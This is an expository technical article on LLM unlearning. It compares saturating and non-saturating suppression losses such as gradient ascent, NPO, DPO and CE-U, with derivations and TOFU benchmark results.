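# Saturating and non-saturating objectives for training AI models to stop a behavior

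## What it means to train a model to stop doing something

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece, or token, at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary. In training it learns things that its developers may later want to remove, such as someone's private details, passages from copyrighted books, the steps for making a dangerous pathogen, or a habit of abusive language. Retraining the model from scratch without the offending data usually costs far too much, so developers instead train the finished model a little further with a suppression loss, which is any training objective meant to make an unwanted output less likely.

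Some losses used to suppress an output stop changing the model once that output is rare. Others keep pushing its probability down just as strongly, even as it falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, and so continue to change the model.

### Probabilities and gradients

Suppose a model can answer questions about Carmen Montenegro, a made-up novelist. When a user asks which genre Montenegro mainly writes in, the model answers "historical fiction", and its developers want it to stop giving that answer.

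Before writing each token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A gap of 1.2, as in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, makes one option about 3.3 times as probable as another. Because the probabilities add up to one, "historical" can become less likely as the next word only if other options become more likely. A suppression loss may or may not specify which ones.

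Training uses the logarithm of a token's probability, called the log-probability, which is 0 when the token is certain and falls without limit as the probability nears zero. A drop from one in ten to one in a hundred lowers the log-probability as much as a drop from one in a million to one in ten million. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, which is the negative log-probability of the text that the model should produce. To lower any loss, an optimizer computes the loss's gradient, a list of slopes showing how much the loss would change if each of the model's internal numbers moved slightly. It then adjusts those numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A loss also has a slope with respect to each logit, and its slope with respect to the unwanted answer's logits is its push against that answer.

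Several of these losses also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(*p*‖*q*) is the average of log(*p*/*q*) over outcomes drawn from *p*. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping *p* and *q* generally changes the value.

The starting model is the model before suppression training, and many losses compare the current model to it. The forget set holds the examples that the model should unlearn, here the questions and answers about Montenegro. The retain set holds examples on which the model should stay the same. Most recipes add a retain term to the suppression loss. This term is computed on the retain set and is either ordinary prediction loss or a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model.

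### The fictitious authors of TOFU

The Montenegro example comes from a benchmark called the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. No model could have learned about these people in its earlier training, so experimenters know exactly where the knowledge came from. Five passes over the pairs raised the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones (ROUGE-L recall, on a scale of 0 to 1) from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set, which is the data to be unlearned, covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10% of the data). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. A shared testbed makes methods easier to compare, but facts from a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than habits from the whole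 of pretraining.

The design also provides a standard for correct forgetting. Experimenters can train a second copy on the retain set alone, without the unwanted data. This copy is the never-trained reference, and a model has forgotten correctly if it behaves like the reference. The reference was never trained on facts about Montenegro, but it will sometimes guess historical fiction because the genre is common. The correct probability of the unwanted answer is therefore low but not zero.

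TOFU's main measure on the forget set is the truth ratio, which is the average probability of several false answers ("Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance") divided by the probability of a reworded true answer, with each probability adjusted for length. Maini and colleagues compute this ratio for every forget-set question in both the unlearned model and the never-trained reference, then compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose p-value they call forget quality. A high value means the test did not detect a difference between the models, which is weaker than showing that they are the same. Forget quality is useful here because it drops both when a model forgets too little and when it overshoots the reference. A separate score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers covering the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so one very low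 number makes the whole score low. On the 1% forget set, none of the four baseline methods reached a forget quality of 0.05, even after ten passes.

### Four ways to suppress an answer

Fine-tuning on refusals trains the model to refuse instead of giving the old answer. Developers pair each question in the forget set with "I do not know the answer", or one of a hundred variants, and train on these pairs as on any others. The old answer never appears in the loss, so its probability falls only because the refusal's probability rises. Maini and colleagues call this method "preference optimization", which is confusing because their loss contains no rejected answer. They also tried a true preference loss and found it unstable.

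Unlearning trains on examples of the bad behavior, called the forget set. Gradient ascent (GA), the simplest version, raises the model's prediction loss on these examples instead of lowering it. Yao, Xu and Liu, in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used GA to stop models of up to 7 billion parameters from giving harmful replies. They added a KL term to limit changes in the model's answers to ordinary questions and, in one variant, a term that trains it on random unrelated replies. Bad replies are cheaper to collect than good ones, because user reports and deliberate probing turn up many of them, while good replies often have to come from paid writers. But plain GA doesn't specify what the model should say instead, and Yao and colleagues accept nonsense or unrelated text in place of a harmful reply.

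Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. In the Montenegro example, the preferred reply might be a refusal and the rejected one "historical fiction". *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses DPO as its main unlearning objective. Removing the preferred reply from the DPO formula gives negative preference optimization (NPO), so preference training and unlearning are closely related. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed NPO as a replacement for gradient ascent. NPO needs only bad examples, and its effect weakens as the model becomes less likely to produce them.

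In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes low-scoring replies rarer. Any reply that named historical fiction would get a penalty. A comment under the LessWrong post *unlearning needs to be more selective progress report* suggests that GA and negative reward are the same thing. They are the same for a single sampled reply under the simplest training rule. But training on a forget set uses the answer "historical fiction" at every pass, however rare it has become, whereas a penalty can act only when the model produces that answer.

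### When the push stops

A saturating loss is a suppression loss whose push against an unwanted output fades to zero as that output's probability falls to zero. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*. They require that, at every token of the unwanted answer, the size of the loss's slope stay below some function of that token's probability that goes to zero as the probability does. NPO met this condition at every checkpoint they examined.

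With a non-saturating loss, the training pressure against an output does not weaken as the output becomes rare. Gradient ascent (GA), the standard example, "lacks any sample-wise stopping criterion" (*BalDRO*, 2026), so it keeps pushing just as hard on examples the model has already unlearned.

"Unbounded" describes a loss's value, not its slope. An unbounded loss can fall without limit. GA is both unbounded and non-saturating, which is probably why people conflate the two ideas.

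The push from a target-anchored loss fades or reverses at a stated level or distribution rather than at probability zero. UNDIAL, one of the methods that Yin and colleagues analyze, trains the model to match a fixed copy of the starting model's predictions in which the unwanted token's score is partly reduced. The loss lowers the token's probability when it is above the target level and raises it when it is below. *BLADE* (2026) sets the level by entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are. Once the prediction at a position is spread out enough, the slope of the loss there is exactly zero.

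| Loss | Push as the unwanted answer nears probability zero | Can the loss fall without limit? |
|---|---|---|
| GA | Stays near full strength | Yes |
| NPO | Fades to zero | No |
| UNDIAL | Reverses, back toward the target | No |
| −log(−log *p*) | Fades to zero | Yes |

The formula in the last row is a constructed example that no one uses as a method. If *p* is the probability of the unwanted answer, the formula's push shrinks roughly as 1/log(1/*p*), which goes to zero so slowly that the loss still decreases without limit. A loss can therefore be saturating and unbounded, while UNDIAL is bounded without being saturating. The two properties are not fully independent, though, because a downward push that never drops below some fixed strength makes the loss unbounded. A logit can fall indefinitely, and each unit it falls lowers the loss by at least that fixed amount.

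Many of these experiments use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales its steps to the recent size of the gradient (Zhang and colleagues mention this when they vary the weights of their loss terms). A fading push therefore matters mainly because the retain term then outweighs it.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse of models under GA to a gradient that doesn't shrink as training proceeds. Yin and colleagues argue that the shrinking gradient of saturating losses helps explain why a little retraining restores the forgotten answers.

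### The older meaning of "saturating"

In work on generative adversarial networks, "saturating" and "non-saturating" have nearly the opposite sense. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator, which makes fake samples, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability *D* that a sample is real. In their basic formulation, the generator minimizes log(1 − *D*) on its fakes. Early in training the fakes are poor, so the discriminator gives them a *D* near 0 and this loss goes flat. Its slope with respect to the discriminator's logit has size *D*, so at *D* = 0.01 the slope is a hundredth of its maximum, even though the generator still needs the most improvement. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended maximizing log *D* instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls this version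 the "heuristic, non-saturating game", and according to *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), the experiments published in 2014 already used this version.

In GAN training, saturation is a defect because the gradient vanishes while the generator is still failing. When a model is trained to stop a behavior, the gradient vanishes after the training has succeeded, so saturation may be useful because it limits further changes to the model.

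GA saturates in the older sense but is the standard example of a non-saturating loss in the newer one. Yang (2025), in *CE-U*, objects to the older kind of saturation, in which GA's gradient vanishes when the model is very confident of the unwanted answer. Yang adds that the gradient explodes at low confidence. That is true of the slope with respect to the probability *p*, which grows as 1/*p*, but the slope with respect to the token's logit levels off at 1.

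The older problem also occurs in unlearning. Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, studied language models that fill in blanked-out tokens in no fixed order. They trained the model to match what the frozen starting model predicts when it cannot see the question. Minimizing KL(model‖target) gives almost no slope where the model is nearly certain of a memorized token, so training stalls before it has done much to suppress that token. Minimizing KL(target‖model) gives a slope equal to the difference between the model's probability and the target's. Both objectives have the same minimum in theory. On TOFU, 92.2% of the answer tokens tested began with a probability above 0.9. After nine passes, the share was 35.5% with KL(model‖target) and 8.5% with KL(target‖model), and both figures had stopped falling.

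*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* uses *saturation* in another sense, to mean giving more weight to examples that training has not yet dealt with sufficiently.

### Knowledge and tendency

Using abusive language is a tendency rather than a piece of knowledge like Montenegro's genre, and a model could in principle lose it while still knowing what abuse looks like. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate)* (2025) describes a training method based on this distinction. The model learns to predict the low-risk tokens in a text as usual, while the high-risk tokens are either left out of the loss or given a loss that discourages them. Maini and colleagues also separate knowledge from tendencies, and they leave what they call behavior-level unlearning out of TOFU.

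*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the difference matters for the choice of loss. For dangerous knowledge about biology and computer security, the researchers steered the model's internal activations toward a random direction. The same objective reduced toxic language by only 2–3%. They then found directions associated with toxicity in nine layers and trained the model to remove the components of its activations along those directions. This reduced toxicity by 6–24% across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. However, on their combined score for forgetting and retained ability, only Llama3.1-8B clearly improved over the untouched model (0.34 to 0.43), while the other three improved by 0.02 or 0.03. Both objectives also act on activations and not on output probabilities, so the experiment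 does not show whether GA or NPO would suit a tendency better, but it does make it risky to assume that a result about fictitious authors also holds for a tendency.

Atil and colleagues also cite earlier work in which DPO made a model less toxic without erasing the internal directions that promote toxicity. The model's activations bypassed those directions instead. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists "suppressed but recoverable skill" as the typical failure when the target of unlearning is a secret, a behavior or a capability.

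Removing knowledge and removing a tendency also differ in when training is finished. For knowledge about Montenegro, the goal is to match a model that was never trained on it, which implies a stopping point. Yao and colleagues explicitly choose not to use that standard for harmful replies. They want outputs to differ as much as possible from the bad example, and that goal has no natural end point.

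Suppression training can produce avoidance, over-suppression, anti-behavior, or a mixture of them. In avoidance, the model seldom gives the unwanted answer and otherwise behaves as it should. In over-suppression, the model loses behavior it should have kept, such as discussing real historical novelists, or gives the target answer less often than it should, never guessing "historical fiction" even for an author it knows nothing about. In anti-behavior, the model actively and systematically does the opposite of the unwanted behavior, which a never-trained reference model would not do. For example, it might insist that Montenegro has never written historical fiction. Distinguishing anti-behavior from avoidance requires tests designed for that purpose.

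## How hard each loss pushes as the behavior becomes rare

The push of a loss on an unwanted token is the slope of the loss with respect to the token's logit, *z*. A positive slope means that the optimizer lowers the logit. In the Montenegro example, the unwanted token is "historical", the first word of the old answer, and *p* is its probability.

Under softmax, log *p* (a natural logarithm, here and below) equals *z* minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated logits over the whole vocabulary. A small rise in *z* raises the first term by the full amount and the second by *p* times that amount, so log *p* has slope 1 − *p* with respect to *z*. Any other token's logit appears only in the sum, so raising it lowers log *p* at a rate equal to that token's probability.

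### Gradient ascent and replacement answers

Gradient ascent (GA) minimizes log *p*, so its push is 1 − *p*. The push is 0.5 when the model gives "historical" half the time, 0.99 when it does so one time in a hundred, and almost exactly 1 when the word is rarer still. *SIEVE* (2026), an unlearning method for models that take images as well as text, uses the same loss and derives that each step also raises every competing token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most.

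Fine-tuning on a refusal minimizes the negative log-probability of the refusal's first word, "I". This pushes down every competing word, including "historical", with a strength equal to that word's probability, which for "historical" is *p*. When *p* is 0.001, the push is also 0.001, compared with 0.999 under GA. The push on "historical" approaches zero as the probability of "I" approaches one.

Refusal training also pushes directly against the old answer only at the point where the refusal and the old answer first differ. The refusal never contains the word "historical", so the loss doesn't directly lower the probability that "fiction" follows it. A model could learn to refuse and still complete the old answer when a user supplies its opening. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored how much of the memorized answers a Llama-2-7B model retained after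 training to unlearn 1% of TOFU. The score rose from 0.80 to 0.84 under refusal training and fell to 0.06 under GA, with the same kind of KL penalty. The lack of a direct push on later words may partly explain the difference.

### Unlikelihood training and CE-U

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method to stop language models from repeating themselves. Without it, when the model always picked the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For each token that already appears in the context, except the correct next one, the method adds −log(1 − *p*) to the loss, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token.

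The slope of that term with respect to *p* is 1/(1 − *p*), and the slope of *p* with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying them gives a push of *p*, the same as with a replacement answer. A fading push suits this use well because most words in the context are ordinary ones that the model will have to use again, and the loss acts strongly only on those the model is about to repeat.

In practice, Welleck and colleagues kept the ordinary prediction loss and added the new term with weight α. The prediction loss already pushes the unwanted token's logit down by *p*, because that token competes with the correct one, so the total push is (1 + α)*p*. With α = 1, training raises the logits of all tokens other than these two when *p* is above one half and lowers them when it is below.

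Yang's CE-U loss (for "cross entropy unlearning") produces the same push in a different way. It takes the model's own prediction, sets the unwanted token's logit to minus infinity, and trains the model toward the result as a fixed target. In that target the unwanted token has probability zero, and its former probability is spread over the other tokens in proportion to their own. With a fixed target, the slope at each logit is the model's probability minus the target's, which for the unwanted token is *p* − 0, or *p*.

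For a competitor with probability *q*, the slope is *q* − *q*/(1 − *p*) = −*pq*/(1 − *p*), the same as for the unlikelihood term. So with one unwanted token per position, CE-U and the unlikelihood term produce the same gradient at every logit, and any difference between their results would have to come from the data, the other loss terms or the training settings. Yang also describes a general version in which the target gives the unwanted token a chosen probability *s*. This version's push is *p* − *s*, which makes it target-anchored.

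On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, Yang reports a forget quality of 0.16 for CE-U on the 1% forget set, 0.002 on the 5% set and about 10⁻⁸ on the 10% set. Only the 1% result passes the usual threshold of 0.05. Model utility was 0.61, 0.61 and 0.55, respectively. The loss leaves out the first token of each answer. This began as a bug, but Yang kept it because the results improved, reasoning that the first token mostly reflects a reply's style and not its facts.

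### Whether gradient ascent explodes

Yang criticizes GA because its gradient vanishes at high confidence and explodes at low confidence. Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism. They write GA's gradient as 1/*p* times the gradient of *p*, call 1/*p* the "inverse confidence" term, and consider it the main cause of excessive unlearning.

The factor 1/*p* is the slope of log *p* with respect to *p*, and at *p* = 0.001 it equals 1,000. But a network produces logits, and at *p* = 0.001 a small change in the logit moves the probability by only 0.000999 times as much. The slope of log *p* with respect to the logit is the product of these two numbers, 0.999. In general it is 1/*p* times *p*(1 − *p*), or 1 − *p*, which is also the formula Yang derives for the logit. So GA's gradient does vanish at high confidence and explode at low confidence, as Yang complains, but the first happens only with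 respect to the logit and the second only with respect to the probability.

I think the logit is the better variable here, though it does not settle everything.

Even when a loss's gradient with respect to the logits is bounded, its gradient with respect to the network's weights can be large. Yin and colleagues note that the weight gradient of gradient ascent (GA) is at most √2 times the sensitivity of the logits to the weights, but that sensitivity has no bound.

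GA's gradient apparently does grow. Wang and colleagues tracked the dot product between the gradient of GA's loss and the gradient of the prediction loss on the same forget set, which equals minus the squared length of GA's gradient. On Llama-2-7B, it went from about 0 to −350,000, a gradient length of roughly 590, and then returned to near zero. The most extreme values came between steps 20 and 40 of about 60. The factor 1/*p* cannot explain the rise, because the gradient of *p* contains a factor *p* that cancels it. It cannot explain the later fall either, since *p* was still shrinking. The change must come from inside the network. In their benchmark runs, they capped the gradient's length at 1, so a huge gradient could not cause a correspondingly huge step.

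Their proposed fix, weighted gradient ascent, works whichever explanation is right. It multiplies each token's term by *p*^α and holds that weight fixed during differentiation, so the push becomes *p*^α(1 − *p*). They used α = 5 for the smaller forget sets and α = 7 for the largest. With α = 5, the push never exceeds 0.07, and at *p* = 0.1 it is below 0.00001.

The part of Yang's complaint that concerns vanishing gradients holds up better. GA pushes least at the start, when the model is most certain of the answer it should unlearn. When that answer's probability *p* is 0.99, the push is 0.01. Unlearning usually targets memorized tokens, which Garber and Tirer describe as starting with nearly all of the probability.

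### Negative preference optimization on a single token

Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the current model to the starting model. Let *r* be the current probability of the unwanted answer divided by its starting probability, and let *b* be a positive setting that Zhang and colleagues call the inverse temperature. The loss is

(2/*b*) · log(1 + *r*^*b*)

and its slope with respect to the answer's log-probability is

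2*r*^*b* / (1 + *r*^*b*).

GA's slope with respect to the same quantity is always 1, so NPO is GA weighted by this expression. The weight is 1 at the start, when *r* is 1, and falls toward zero as the answer becomes rarer. The push on each token is the weight times 1 − *p*.

The setting *b* controls how fast the weight falls. As *b* goes to 0, *r*^*b* goes to 1 for any positive *r*, so the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes GA. The loss also approaches GA's, apart from constants. For small *b*, *r*^*b* is about 1 + *b* log *r*, so the loss is about (2/*b*) log 2 + log *r*. The first term is a constant, and log *r* is GA's loss minus the starting model's log-probability, which training does not change. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for both the loss and its gradient.

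The next table compares the pushes on an answer of one token that starts at a probability of 0.5, with *b* = 0.1.

| Current probability *p* | GA | Unlikelihood, CE-U or a replacement answer | NPO's weight | NPO's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On a single token, NPO barely saturates. Its push is larger when the token's probability is one in a thousand than at the start, because the factor 1 − *p* grows faster at first than the weight shrinks. The weight falls to one half only when *r*^0.1 falls to 1/3, or *r* to 1/59,049. The token's probability is then about one in 118,000.

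A toy model shows what these pushes do over time. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and each training step changes their logits directly by 0.1 times the slope. The unwanted token starts with a probability of 0.99, as a well-memorized fact might. The approximate step counts are below.

| Fall in the unwanted token's probability | GA | NPO, *b* = 0.1 | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.5 | 510 | 510 | 28 |
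| 0.5 to 0.01 | 28 | 32 | 510 |
| 0.01 to 0.0001 | 23 | 35 | 49,500 |

GA takes hundreds of steps to lower the token's probability to 50%, then only 28 more to reach 1%. Each further hundredfold drop takes another 23 steps. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability quickly at first, then slows almost to a stop. NPO stays close to GA throughout. The step counts mean little outside the toy model, because real training changes weights that many tokens share, and AdamW would narrow the differences by scaling up its steps where gradients are small.

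### Why whole answers saturate

NPO nevertheless has a reputation for pushing less as the behavior becomes rare, and on the usual benchmarks it does, because the answers are long. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log *r* is the sum of the changes in its tokens' log-probabilities.

If each token in a 50-token answer loses one nat, its log-probability falls by 1 and its probability falls to 37% of the starting value. A token that began at 0.9 is now at 0.33, which is hardly forgotten, but the answer as a whole has lost 50 nats. With *b* = 0.1, *r*^*b* is *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, so NPO's weight is about 0.013. GA would push the token now at 0.33 with a strength of 0.67, while NPO pushes it with a strength of 0.009. A one-token answer that had lost one nat would still have a weight of 0.95.

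The weight reaches one half once the answer's log-probability has fallen by about 11 nats, regardless of how the drop is divided among its tokens. If the drop is spread evenly over the 50-token answer, each token's log-probability falls by 0.22 nats, which leaves the token with 80% of its starting probability.

NPO's push depends only on *b* times the answer's total drop in log-probability, so if each token drops by the same amount, making an answer ten times longer has the same effect as making *b* ten times larger. A value of *b* that suits full sentences may therefore hardly restrain NPO on a short answer like "historical fiction". In a forget set with answers of mixed length, the push fades first on the long ones.

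The tokens of an answer also share a single weight, so one of them can switch off the push on all the others. If the log-probability of the word "historical" alone fell by 50 nats, the weight would again be 0.013. Yin and colleagues point out this effect, and their measurements are compatible with it. After training with each of fourteen methods, a 1-billion-parameter model gave the old answer's token an average probability of 0.8–15% at the position where it was least certain, while the average over all tokens was 29–83%. This is weak evidence of that effect because methods without a fading push ended in the same range, and choosing the least certain position favors low numbers.

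Wang and colleagues checked this more directly by plotting NPO's average weight on the 5% forget set of TOFU, which dropped quickly from 1 to 0. They then built a version that computes each token's weight from its own ratio. After tuning, *b* was 0.5 for the ordinary version and 4 or 5 for the token-wise one. That change is in the direction expected from the arithmetic above. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 keeps a weight of 0.62 at *b* = 0.5, but only 0.003 at *b* = 4.

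Other researchers have also moved to token-level weights. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes NPO as GA with one weight per example and cites evidence that weighted gradient ascent, which weights each token separately, works better. *CALIBURN* (2026) gives smaller weights to tokens that the model already finds unlikely. In a case study, it rates NPO's effect on individual tokens as less precise than its own method's, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single Harry Potter answer chosen by the researchers who proposed that method.

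### Direct preference optimization and the gap between two answers

For direct preference optimization (DPO), give the preferred and the rejected reply each its own ratio *r* to the starting model, and let the margin *m* be log *r* for the preferred reply minus log *r* for the rejected one. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, the loss is

−(1/*b*) · log σ(*b* · *m*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*).

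Its slope with respect to the rejected reply's log-probability is σ(−*b* · *m*). The slope for the preferred reply has the same size and the opposite sign. At the start, the margin *m* is 0 and the slope is 0.5. The slope shrinks as *m* grows, and it depends on the rejected reply's probability only through *m*.

Suppose that *b* is 0.1 and the rejected reply becomes a thousand times rarer. If the preferred reply has not changed, the margin is 6.9 and the weight is 0.33. If the preferred reply has also become a thousand times rarer, the margin is 0 and the weight is still 0.5, as it would be if both had become a billion times rarer. DPO can therefore keep pushing at its initial strength against a reply the model would almost never produce.

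The weight can also shrink too early. If training makes a refusal 30 nats more likely, the weight falls below 0.05. By then, the refusal's first word has replaced the old answer's first word, but every later word of the old answer may be as likely as before, given the words that precede it.

When both replies are single tokens, the softmax sum cancels out of the margin, leaving the difference between their two logits. The loss therefore pushes only on those two logits, and its push on the rejected token's logit equals the weight, without the factor 1 − *p*.

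Yang observes that the part of DPO's gradient that lowers the rejected reply is GA's gradient times the weight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separate this part from the part that raises the preferred reply and measure how much each contributes during training. Both parts have the same weight, but when they trained Pythia-2.8B on general preference data, the preferred part accounted for most of the model's movement toward its final replies on prompts like those in training. The rejected part had no clear effect there.

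Removing the preferred reply from the margin leaves *m* = −log *r* for the rejected reply, and the weight becomes *r*^*b*/(1 + *r*^*b*). This is NPO's weight, apart from a factor of 2. NPO's margin depends only on the rejected reply's probability, so NPO saturates as that probability falls.

### A formal definition of saturation

The condition that Yin and colleagues set for a saturating loss has an exact form. Let ℓ be the loss on one example from the forget set, and let *z*ₜ and *p*ₜ be the logit and probability of the *t*-th token of the unwanted answer. The loss is token-saturating if there is a function ρ, never negative and never decreasing, such that ρ(*p*) goes to 0 as *p* goes to 0 and

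|∂ℓ/∂*z*ₜ| ≤ ρ(*p*ₜ)

for every answer token of every example.

The unlikelihood term and CE-U satisfy this definition with ρ(*p*) = *p*, and weighted gradient ascent satisfies it with ρ(*p*) = *p*^α. GA does not, because 1 − *p* goes to 1 as *p* goes to 0. Adding a retain term does not change this, because the definition concerns only the loss on the forget set. DPO does not satisfy it either, because its weight can stay at 0.5 while both replies become arbitrarily rare. JensUn, which Yin and colleagues also analyze, uses a symmetric relative of the KL divergence to pull the model toward a target with almost no probability on the unwanted token. It satisfies the definition, with ρ(*p*) shrinking roughly like *p*|log *p*|.

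NPO passes if no token of the answer has become more likely than it was in the starting model. In that case, the answer's log-probability has fallen by at least as much as any single token's, and the push on a token is at most 2(*p*ₜ/*p*₀)^*b*, where *p*₀ is that token's starting probability. If some tokens have become more likely, their gains could offset the drops in others and keep the shared weight high. There is little room for such gains when the model has memorized the answer.

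The definition covers only the limit, and NPO can approach it very slowly. For a token that started at 0.5, with *b* = 0.1, the bound at *p* = 0.001 is 1.07, more than GA's push can ever be. The bound drops below 1 only after the token is 1,024 times rarer than it was at the start.

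## Gradient ascent compared with negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent (GA) pushes hardest on answers that the model has already stopped giving. To see how this affects the model, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran GA alone for ten passes over the 5% forget set of TOFU. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell. Model utility quickly dropped to zero, the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply, and the output turned to gibberish. They called this "catastrophic collapse".

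Forget quality drops when a model overshoots the never-trained reference, as well as when it relearns the forgotten data. GA first moves the model toward the reference and then past it, so forget quality fell even though the model was not relearning the data.

Zhang and colleagues think some movement away from the starting model is probably unavoidable, because unlearning has to undo some earlier training. They blame the collapse on how fast the model moves, which under gradient ascent does not decrease as the model forgets.

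### Linear and logarithmic drift

They proved a version of this for logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights. It gives an input *x* the label 1 with probability σ(*x* · θ), where θ is the list of weights and *x* · θ is the logit. Suppose that training uses *n* forget examples and a learning rate η. Let *D*(*t*) be the distance the model has moved after *t* steps, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in its logits on those examples. Under GA,

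*a* · η*t*/√*n* ≤ *D*(*t*) ≤ *A* · η*t*/√*n*

and under negative preference optimization (NPO),

*c*√*n* · log(1 + *k* · η*t*/*n*) ≤ *D*(*t*) ≤ *c*√*n* · log(1 + *K* · η*t*/*n*).

Here *a*, *A*, *c*, *k* and *K* are positive constants that do not depend on *t*. The distance therefore grows linearly with the number of steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO.

Once the unwanted answer is rare, gradient ascent (GA) lowers its log-probability by nearly the same amount at every step. Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies that amount by a weight that shrinks exponentially as the log-probability falls, so the total drop grows as the logarithm of the number of steps. If GA lowers the log-probability by one nat per step, it needs 10 steps for a drop of 10 nats, 50 for 50 nats and 100 for 100 nats. NPO with *b* = 0.1 needs about 14, 760 and 110,000 steps for the same drops.

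The proof assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, and that the inputs are linearly independent and neither too long nor too short. Any two inputs must also be nearly perpendicular, with an inner product no larger than a constant divided by *n*. Training is plain gradient descent on the forget set, without a retain term.

Large networks break most of these assumptions. Twenty questions about one novelist probably look similar to a language model, AdamW is not plain gradient descent, and a deep network's internal features change during training. More fundamentally, the theorem includes no retain set, so it cannot show damage to anything the model should keep. In logistic regression, training moves θ only along the forget inputs, so the prediction for an input perpendicular to all of them stays the same however long GA runs. Collapse requires some overlap between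 what the model should forget and what it should keep, and the theorem does not address how much they overlap in a language model.

*Stable Forgetting* (2025) extends the analysis to networks with many layers and proves that weights and gradients can grow without bound under GA. According to *BLADE*, real transformers do not reach that point because layer normalization and finite-precision arithmetic keep their logits bounded. The theorems therefore offer a reason for GA's speed, but the evidence that GA ruins language models comes from experiments.

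### The TOFU results of 2024

Zhang and colleagues compared GA, NPO, refusal training and direct preference optimization (DPO) on Llama-2-7B-chat, with and without terms to protect other knowledge. They ran each method for ten passes over the forget set and averaged the results over five random seeds. They plotted each method at the pass where its forget quality peaked.

On the 1% forget set, all three NPO variants reached nearly perfect forget quality, and some older methods also passed the usual threshold of 0.05. On the 5% set, only the NPO variants passed. On the 10% set, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's utility.

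NPO with a retain term was again the only method to pass on larger forget sets of 20% and 30%. At 50%, its forget quality was only about 0.001 with the default settings, but it passed when the retain term had five times the weight of the NPO term. With twelve times the weight, it also passed at 90%, where the model had to forget 180 of the 200 authors. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases. These were the first successes on forget sets of that size, and they were partly due to the tuned retain term.

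Unexpectedly, raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 on the 10% forget set improved forget quality as well as utility. Raising it to 5 improved utility further but made forget quality worse. The paper conjectures that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model gives fluent answers with the wrong names. The reference model, which was never trained on the forget set, gives the same kind of answer. On a measure that rewarded only the absence of the old answer, the retain term might not have helped.

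These scores vary widely across other runs on the same benchmark. For GA alone on the 5% forget set, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a forget quality of 0.05 and a utility of 0.37, while *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and a utility of 0. The most likely explanation is that the two models were at different stages of the collapse.

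### Stopping gradient ascent early

If GA passes close to the reference on its way to collapse, one could stop it there, or use a learning rate so small that it never gets much further. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) gives some theoretical support for this. It proves that for linear models, and for two-layer networks with high-dimensional data, one GA step of the right size on a single training example gives a model close to one retrained without that example. Practitioners already limit GA to a few passes, and it often works on small forget sets, according to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025).

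It is hard to know when to stop GA. On the 1% forget set, Zhang and colleagues saw its forget quality peak at the sixth gradient step and then drop sharply, and they found no pattern in the best stopping time across cases. A smaller learning rate keeps forget quality high for more steps, but in their theorem the learning rate and the number of steps appear only as the product η*t*, so halving the learning rate only doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same point. GA has no plateau at any learning rate, whereas NPO's forget quality leveled off after several passes and stayed there.

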